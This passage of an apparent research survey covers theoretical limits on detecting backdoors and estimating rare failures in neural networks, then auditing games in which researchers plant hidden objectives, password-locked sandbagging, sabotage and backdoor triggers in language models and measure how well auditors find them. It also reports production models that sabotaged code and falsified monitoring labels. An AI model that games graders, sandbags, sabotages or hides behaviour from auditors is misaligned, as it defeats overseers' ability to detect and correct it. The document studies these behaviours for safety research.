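| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently | Yes, if ε is small enough | None |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Yes, in the time it takes to evaluate one tree | Inputs are uniformly random |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No | Indistinguishability obfuscation and puncturable pseudorandom functions exist |

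A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Defending a tree is faster than learning one, so a defender doesn't always have to learn a function to protect it.

The negative result for circuits needs two cryptographic tools, indistinguishability obfuscation and a puncturable pseudorandom function. Given two programs with the same length and behaviour, indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites them so that no efficient observer can tell the rewritten versions apart. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. It is puncturable if the key's owner can make a restricted key that works on every input except a chosen one, where the output still looks random to anyone with the restricted key. Together these tools would make public-key cryptography possible, so they can exist together only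 in Cryptomania, and the proof wouldn't apply in the other four worlds.

In the game, the defender's task can stay hard even when the trigger is random, but only because the attacker can choose the circuits. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately obfuscate a network, but no theorem shows that trained networks belong to a class that a fast defender can protect. The theorem about learning random networks doesn't show this because the attacker can choose a backdoored network that is far from random.

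A deceptive AI system might also violate the rule that makes defence possible, which is that the trigger must be a random input. Its trigger would probably be a sign that it had a real opportunity to act, such as access to its own weights. Predictions learned from ordinary inputs could be least reliable in those situations. The defence is more plausible against a third party who must make a backdoor work for inputs chosen by someone else.

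## Estimates where exact answers are out of reach

A verifier who can neither prove that a network is safe nor find an input that makes it misbehave can still estimate how likely misbehaviour is. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover such estimates well, because it describes a lack of information, and a verifier who has the network's weights isn't missing any. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. The digits determine whether it is prime, so in the classical theory the probability is either 0 or 1. But someone limited to mental arithmetic may know that about 6 percent of numbers this large are prime, and can see that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the probability to about 22 percent, so the bet is worth taking, even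 though the number is actually 271 × 28,099.

### The best estimate an efficient program can make

Kosoy scores estimates by their squared error, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. This rewards honest probabilities. If 30 percent of the instances that look alike to a program have the answer "yes", its best estimate for them is 0.3. An efficient program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for a given distribution if, for every efficient rival Q,

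E[(P(x) − answer)²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − answer)²] + ε,

where ε shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the instances grow. If some efficient heuristic errs on only a negligible share of instances, the optimal error is close to zero. The definition is more useful for problems that are hard on average, where some efficient programs still make smaller errors than others.

The simplest example uses a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output. A hard-core bit is a yes-or-no fact about an input x that no efficient program can predict from f(x) noticeably better than by flipping a coin. Kosoy proves that always answering 1/2 is an optimal estimator for such a bit, with a squared error of 1/4, even though f(x) determines the bit.

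Optimal estimates also combine like ordinary probabilities. For hard-core bits from two independent inputs, the optimal estimate that both are 1 is 1/4, and the estimate that at least one is 1 is 3/4. Given that at least one is 1, the estimate that both are is the first divided by the second, or 1/3, as it would be for two coins. Kosoy proves that, for any condition that is not too rare, this division gives an optimal estimator for the instances that satisfy it.

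Under some technical conditions the estimates are also calibrated, so that about 20 percent of the instances rated near 0.2 have the answer "yes". No efficient program can pick out a sizeable group of instances on which the estimates are too high or too low on average. This protects an overseer when someone with similar computing power chooses which instances to present, but not when a stronger system does. A system with access to x could present only the cases where the hard-core bit is 1, and the overseer's estimate would still be 1/2.

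Kosoy shows how to build an optimal estimator, in a somewhat looser sense, when a program can generate instances along with unbiased estimates of their answers. The construction tries every program up to a certain length on generated examples and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. For programs of up to 30 bits, it tests about two billion programs on 810,000 examples each. An optimal estimate can also be useless. If the best efficient answer to "is this network safe?" is 1/2, the overseer learns only that the question is too hard.

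### Prices that no trader can exploit forever

Kosoy's estimators handle questions that someone could eventually check. Logical induction assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including ones such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" that may never be settled. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks a finite amount can make unlimited profits.

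For example, suppose each day brings a statement about a new bit that no efficient program can predict, and the market prices every such statement at 60 cents although only half are true. A trader who sells one share a day earns an average of 10 cents a day, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices for these statements have to approach 50 cents.

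The guarantee concerns only the limit, so it doesn't bound the error in today's estimate about a particular network. A market that misprices the first billion statements can still be a logical inductor, because a trader's profits on those statements are finite. Kosoy's definition is also asymptotic, but it concerns the average error over instances of each large size instead of a single endless sequence. *Logical Induction* (2016) compares the method with Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal way of predicting observations that no computer can carry out. Logical induction is computable, but it too is mainly a standard for judging reasoners.

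### Presuming independence

Neither theory explains how to turn the details of a particular problem into a number. Mathematicians often do this with heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* what rules such arguments should follow.

One example is estimating the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)², and adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,247 pairs. But they are not independent, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. This doubles the chance that neither is divisible by 2, and so doubles the estimate.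 Divisibility by 3 reduces the estimate by a quarter. For two independent numbers, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2.

| Connection taken into account | Multiply by | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
| Division by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Division by 3 | 3/4 | 9,371 |
| Division by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
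| Division by all larger primes | 0.939 | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169. The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, so someone who wanted a high figure could have given only the argument about division by 2. Christiano and colleagues leave this kind of difficulty as their main open problem. They want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. It should accept intuitively valid arguments and reject spurious ones.

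An estimate can also be wrong because it misses a connection. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists Erdős and Ulam's 1971 heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, which says that no two positive nth powers add up to another nth power when n is greater than 2. The simplest argument of this kind assumes that a sum of two nth powers is no more likely to be an nth power than other numbers of its size. It predicts few or no solutions for fourth and higher powers, but it wrongly predicts infinitely many for cubes, where there are none.

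The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such reasoning to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a program classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by running the system would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. However, if the conditions share a cause, the true figure could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The approach therefore works only if such connections can be pointed out.

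### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backwards.

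For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

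One suitable random circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three bits and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible operations on them, and the wiring between layers is random.

P would be an outrageous coincidence if a random circuit shuffled its inputs like a random permutation. For n = 20, there are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros, and each leads to an output of the same form with probability 2⁻²⁰, so about a million of them should. The chance that none does is e^(−2²⁰), or about 1 in 2^(1,500,000). There are at most about 2^(231,000) circuits of this kind, so if only chance were involved, almost certainly none of them would have property P. Yet some do, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which has P because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that advice of reasonable length can always convey the reason a circuit has P.

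Hilton, an ARC researcher, has used the same comparison to explain which coincidences don't need a reason. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, so those ten need no further explanation.

The first condition is worst-case, since V must accept every circuit with property P. The second is average-case, since V may wrongly accept 1 percent of random circuits, including any structured circuits that are rare enough. A reversible circuit can encode a formula so that P holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof of its unsatisfiability.

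V also can't avoid some mistakes. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. By the same calculation, each has about a 1/e (37 percent) chance of having property P by luck. V has to accept all the circuits that do, but they may have no visible feature that distinguishes them from the others.

Advice exists for every circuit with the property, but V's acceptance doesn't prove that a circuit has it, especially if someone chose the circuit. This is the reverse of the planted clique problem, where a certificate is always right but an algorithm may fail to find one. A verifier like V therefore couldn't certify a neural network as safe. ARC hopes instead to estimate how often a network fails on rare inputs. A trained network performs far better on its training data than a random network would, and if every such surprise has an explanation, an algorithm might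 use the explanation to make this estimate. The explanation could be as long as the network and incomprehensible to people.

The case for the conjecture rests mostly on Gowers's intuition. ARC reports that some researchers share it and others don't. Neyman, another ARC researcher, mentions experiments in which small reversible circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but structure is harder to hide in small circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, the conjecture would be both more useful and easier to refute.

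Obfuscating a circuit with property P until no efficient observer can see why the property holds might not refute the conjecture, because the advice could contain the original circuit and the random choices used to obfuscate it. But anyone without that information might be unable to find the advice. The conjecture only guarantees that advice exists, so it could be true without helping an overseer.

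The conjecture might also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but then noticed that a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and would need no explanation. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for a reason like this than to be refuted in a way that has nothing to do with explanations. It also expects that, if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by accident. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

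### Trying to beat sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results, which gives a squared error of about the output's variance divided by N. The principle is that for every type of network, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well in the same time, up to a constant factor, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

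ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a function of n bits averages 0, but it outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ until given a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way.

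The first successes involved random problems with no trained components. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix and the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3SAT formula. Estimating this fraction is much easier than deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. With 1,000 variables and 4,270 clauses, the fraction averages about 10⁻²⁴⁸, so an estimate of zero has almost no squared error but doesn't show whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

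In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of ReLU networks with random weights over Gaussian inputs, without running the networks. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers, each unit receives a weighted sum of many such outputs, which is nearly Gaussian if the layer is wide. The method carries means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

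They proved that, for a fixed number of layers of width n, the method reaches a small enough target error about n times faster than sampling, though the proof covers polynomial units instead of ReLUs. They then tested it on networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The unoptimized code often took longer to run than sampling, even when it used fewer operations.

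The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output unit's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Their method's relative error was typically under 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million.

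ARC eventually wants to train models to have a low estimated probability of catastrophe, which would be another case of selection against an overseer's score. The theorem bounds only the average error over random networks, so training could favour networks whose danger the estimator underestimates. ARC's proposed answer is an explainer that follows the training run, records structure as it appears and takes no longer than the training itself. The estimator would then have to work for whatever networks the training produced.

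In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, and this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The reason may be that the estimates are reliable only for random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order terms important, so the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. This approach could fail for a network that applies a one-way function to its own weights, because the structure that matters might then be in the function's output.

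ARC also tried to find a formal substitute for "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for estimators on their own. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and several estimators for random problems do achieve the improvement. But ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now considers that a strategic mistake, because AI systems were likely to be able to settle it soon.

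Progress on trained networks has been slower. In late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained. In June 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that the group didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling with a mechanistic estimate for one of these models, which has 432 parameters.

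## Audits of models with planted objectives

Auditing games apply the idea of planted problems to real language models. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another group tries to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, the game measures how hard the search is in a trained network. As with planted cliques, there are three separate tasks: detecting that a model has been altered, recovering the planted behaviour, and certifying that a model hides nothing.

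### A model trained to please its grader

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published an auditing game about a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model learned from documents and demonstrations to exploit the graders' biases, and further training taught it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that there were 52 hidden biases and that not every team succeeded, even with tens of researcher-hours.

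A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. At the single-agent rate, just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43 percent of the time, so either the agents tended to fail in the same way or the combining step sometimes discarded the right answer. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

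Finding a model's unusual behaviours is easier than finding the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. When they add the adapter to a new model, the model tends to describe its own unusual behaviour. With the adapter, a replica of the reward-seeking model revealed 16 of its 52 biases in its answers to 100 general questions, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. But it never mentioned that it was trying to please reward models.

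### Success rates on AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 models, covering 14 behaviours planted in four ways. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

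The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper: the model continues many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper: the model writes messages that a user might send | 53.2% |
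| Prefilling with a helper: the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: the tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied inputs. Without it, the first three techniques did no better than chatting. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, which the agent rarely noticed by chatting. With user sampling, the model wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic, from which the agent learned what to test. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

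The way researchers planted a behaviour affected audit success as much as the choice of tool did. Text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80 percent of models trained on documents. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the latter group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

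The agent often failed even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. An interpretability tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. An NP search problem has the same asymmetry, but these failures are only weak evidence of computational hardness, because Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than current models and a better investigator might have drawn the right conclusion from the same features.

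Shenoy and colleagues report a 59 percent success rate on AuditBench with their adapter, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The adapter's advantage may be smaller, since text completion with a helper reached 58 percent in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues.

AuditBench measures only how often an agent finds a planted behaviour. Every model has one, the agent knows this, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Even if an audit never raised false alarms, a success rate of 58 percent would give limited reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the audit finds nothing, that chance falls to 4.5 percent. At the 22 percent success rate of the hardest group, it falls only to 8 percent. Both calculations assume that the hidden behaviour is as easy to find as the planted ones.

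### Telling altered models from clean ones

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute ran about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. The auditors received five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had only harmless quirks, such as switching languages.

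In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, which raised their score to two out of five, the same as they would have scored by flagging every model.

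Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend giving models this training before measuring their abilities. A developer can do this without knowing which models are sandbagging, which avoids the detection problem for this one behaviour. However, models with a password may respond to such training more readily than models that underperform for their own reasons.

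Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on the two sandbaggers. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33 percent of responses, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models that weren't sandbagging. The difference is a useful signal for detection, but the adapter's descriptions didn't match what the models did.

Anthropic had more success in a test of the audit it uses before releasing models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. Within two hours, a human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. The chance of doing this by flipping a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

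The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples from the other two, including explicit statements of a plan to sabotage Anthropic, but lost them when it summarized thousands of transcripts. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The test was also easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

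Lies may also be rare, which is a problem for detectors that examine single answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested three detectors on eight models with hidden goals. One asked the model whether it had been truthful, and the others read its internal activity. For the median model, each detector ranked a lie above an honest answer at least 91 percent of the time. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest answers, each caught only about 40 percent of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, such a detector raises about 50 false alarms for each lie it catches.

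### Recovering hidden triggers

In other tests, auditors look for the trigger of a planted backdoor. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally corrects a user who thinks Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the other triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best methods scored about 0.16 for similarity to the planted triggers, where 1 is a perfect match. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a best score of about 0.17 and a random-guessing score of 0.14.

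Contestants had much less trouble finding other inputs that produced the target texts. A large planted clique is bigger than any clique that arose by chance, but many unplanned inputs can have the same effect on a language model as the planted trigger. Knowing the effect may therefore not be enough to identify the trigger, even with unlimited computation, so the low scores don't show that the problem is computationally hard.

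A 2024 contest rewarded any string that worked as well as the planted backdoor trigger. Lower scores meant a stronger backdoor. In one set of results in *Competition Report* (2024), the model scored 2.5 without a trigger, −7.1 with the planted trigger and −7.0 with the best team's string. That string also shared a run of punctuation marks with the planted trigger.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that something was odd about them. For instance, the models were unusually easy to manipulate with ordinary prompts. Recovering the trigger was harder, even for a defender who knew what the backdoor was meant to do. A standard prompt-optimization method never found the trigger because it kept finding other strings with the same effect. A new method recovered it 42 percent of the time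 by measuring how sharply each candidate disturbs the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests.

The biggest improvement came from using what models remember of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs. Models with backdoors often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
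2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and tests whether the model processes the rest of the prompt with little attention to the string, becomes unusually certain of its next words and departs from its normal answers.
4. It flags the model if one of the best candidates changes its behaviour enough.

| Test | What the searchers knew | Detection | Recovery of the planted trigger |
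|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 challenge (Maloyan and colleagues) | The target texts | Not tested | Similarity of about 0.16 |
| Hughes and colleagues | The backdoor's purpose | Easy to see that something was odd | 42% with the best method |
| Scanner, fixed phrase as output (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Only the model | 36 of 41 models | Average similarity of 0.65 to 1.00, depending on the type of model |
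| Scanner, insecure code as output (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Only the model, plus a test for insecure code | 5 of 6 models | All or much of the trigger in 4 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they designed the scanner for triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter, which people can express in many ways. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it.

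Results from TrojAI, a US government research programme, follow a similar pattern. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that reconstructing triggers worked acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but assumes a small, consistent trigger. A failed search is therefore evidence against simple triggers but little evidence against other kinds.

### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

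Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because researchers add them with short, narrow training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the weights of AuditBench models before and after this training, and finds that the changes in behaviour are concentrated in one dominant direction, which an auditor can isolate and amplify. A behaviour that emerged gradually over months of training might be less concentrated, and there might be no earlier version of the model without it to compare.

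Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this concern. When they planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22 to 26 percent of responses. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, the rate fell to between 8 and 10 percent, though it was zero without the adapter. The older behaviour was also planted, so the experiment doesn't show how well the adapter would work on a behaviour that arose naturally.

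Planted behaviours may also be unusually hard to find. AuditBench models trained on documents originally confessed in about 51 percent of tests, and stronger training by Sheshadri and colleagues reduced this to about 2 percent. A model whose behaviour arose by accident has had no such training. Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbagging models followed a trained habit, with no written reasoning about it for a monitor to read. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the auditors' methods.

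The few tests on behaviours that nobody planted are encouraging but narrow. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains between 3 and 25 percent of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, which strengthens the behaviour more in models already inclined towards it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. The paper also applies it to two unplanted behaviours, apparent distress in Google's Gemma 3 during long conversations and false claims by a Qwen model that it had run code. In both cases the researchers already knew what to look for. The method can therefore help confirm a suspicion, but an auditor still has to think of the behaviour first, which was the hardest step for AuditBench's agent.

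### Audits of production models

Audits have found unplanned behaviour in models that companies release. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, an automated agent held hundreds of test conversations with it in parallel and found, among other things, a tendency the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The same agent found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models, though people had to review many transcripts to identify them. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems.

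These findings show that audits can detect real problems, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many problems the audits missed. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 transcripts with the same settings as a production audit. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, that many transcripts have only a 19 percent chance of including an example, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Treutlein and colleagues conclude from their game only that the audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company.
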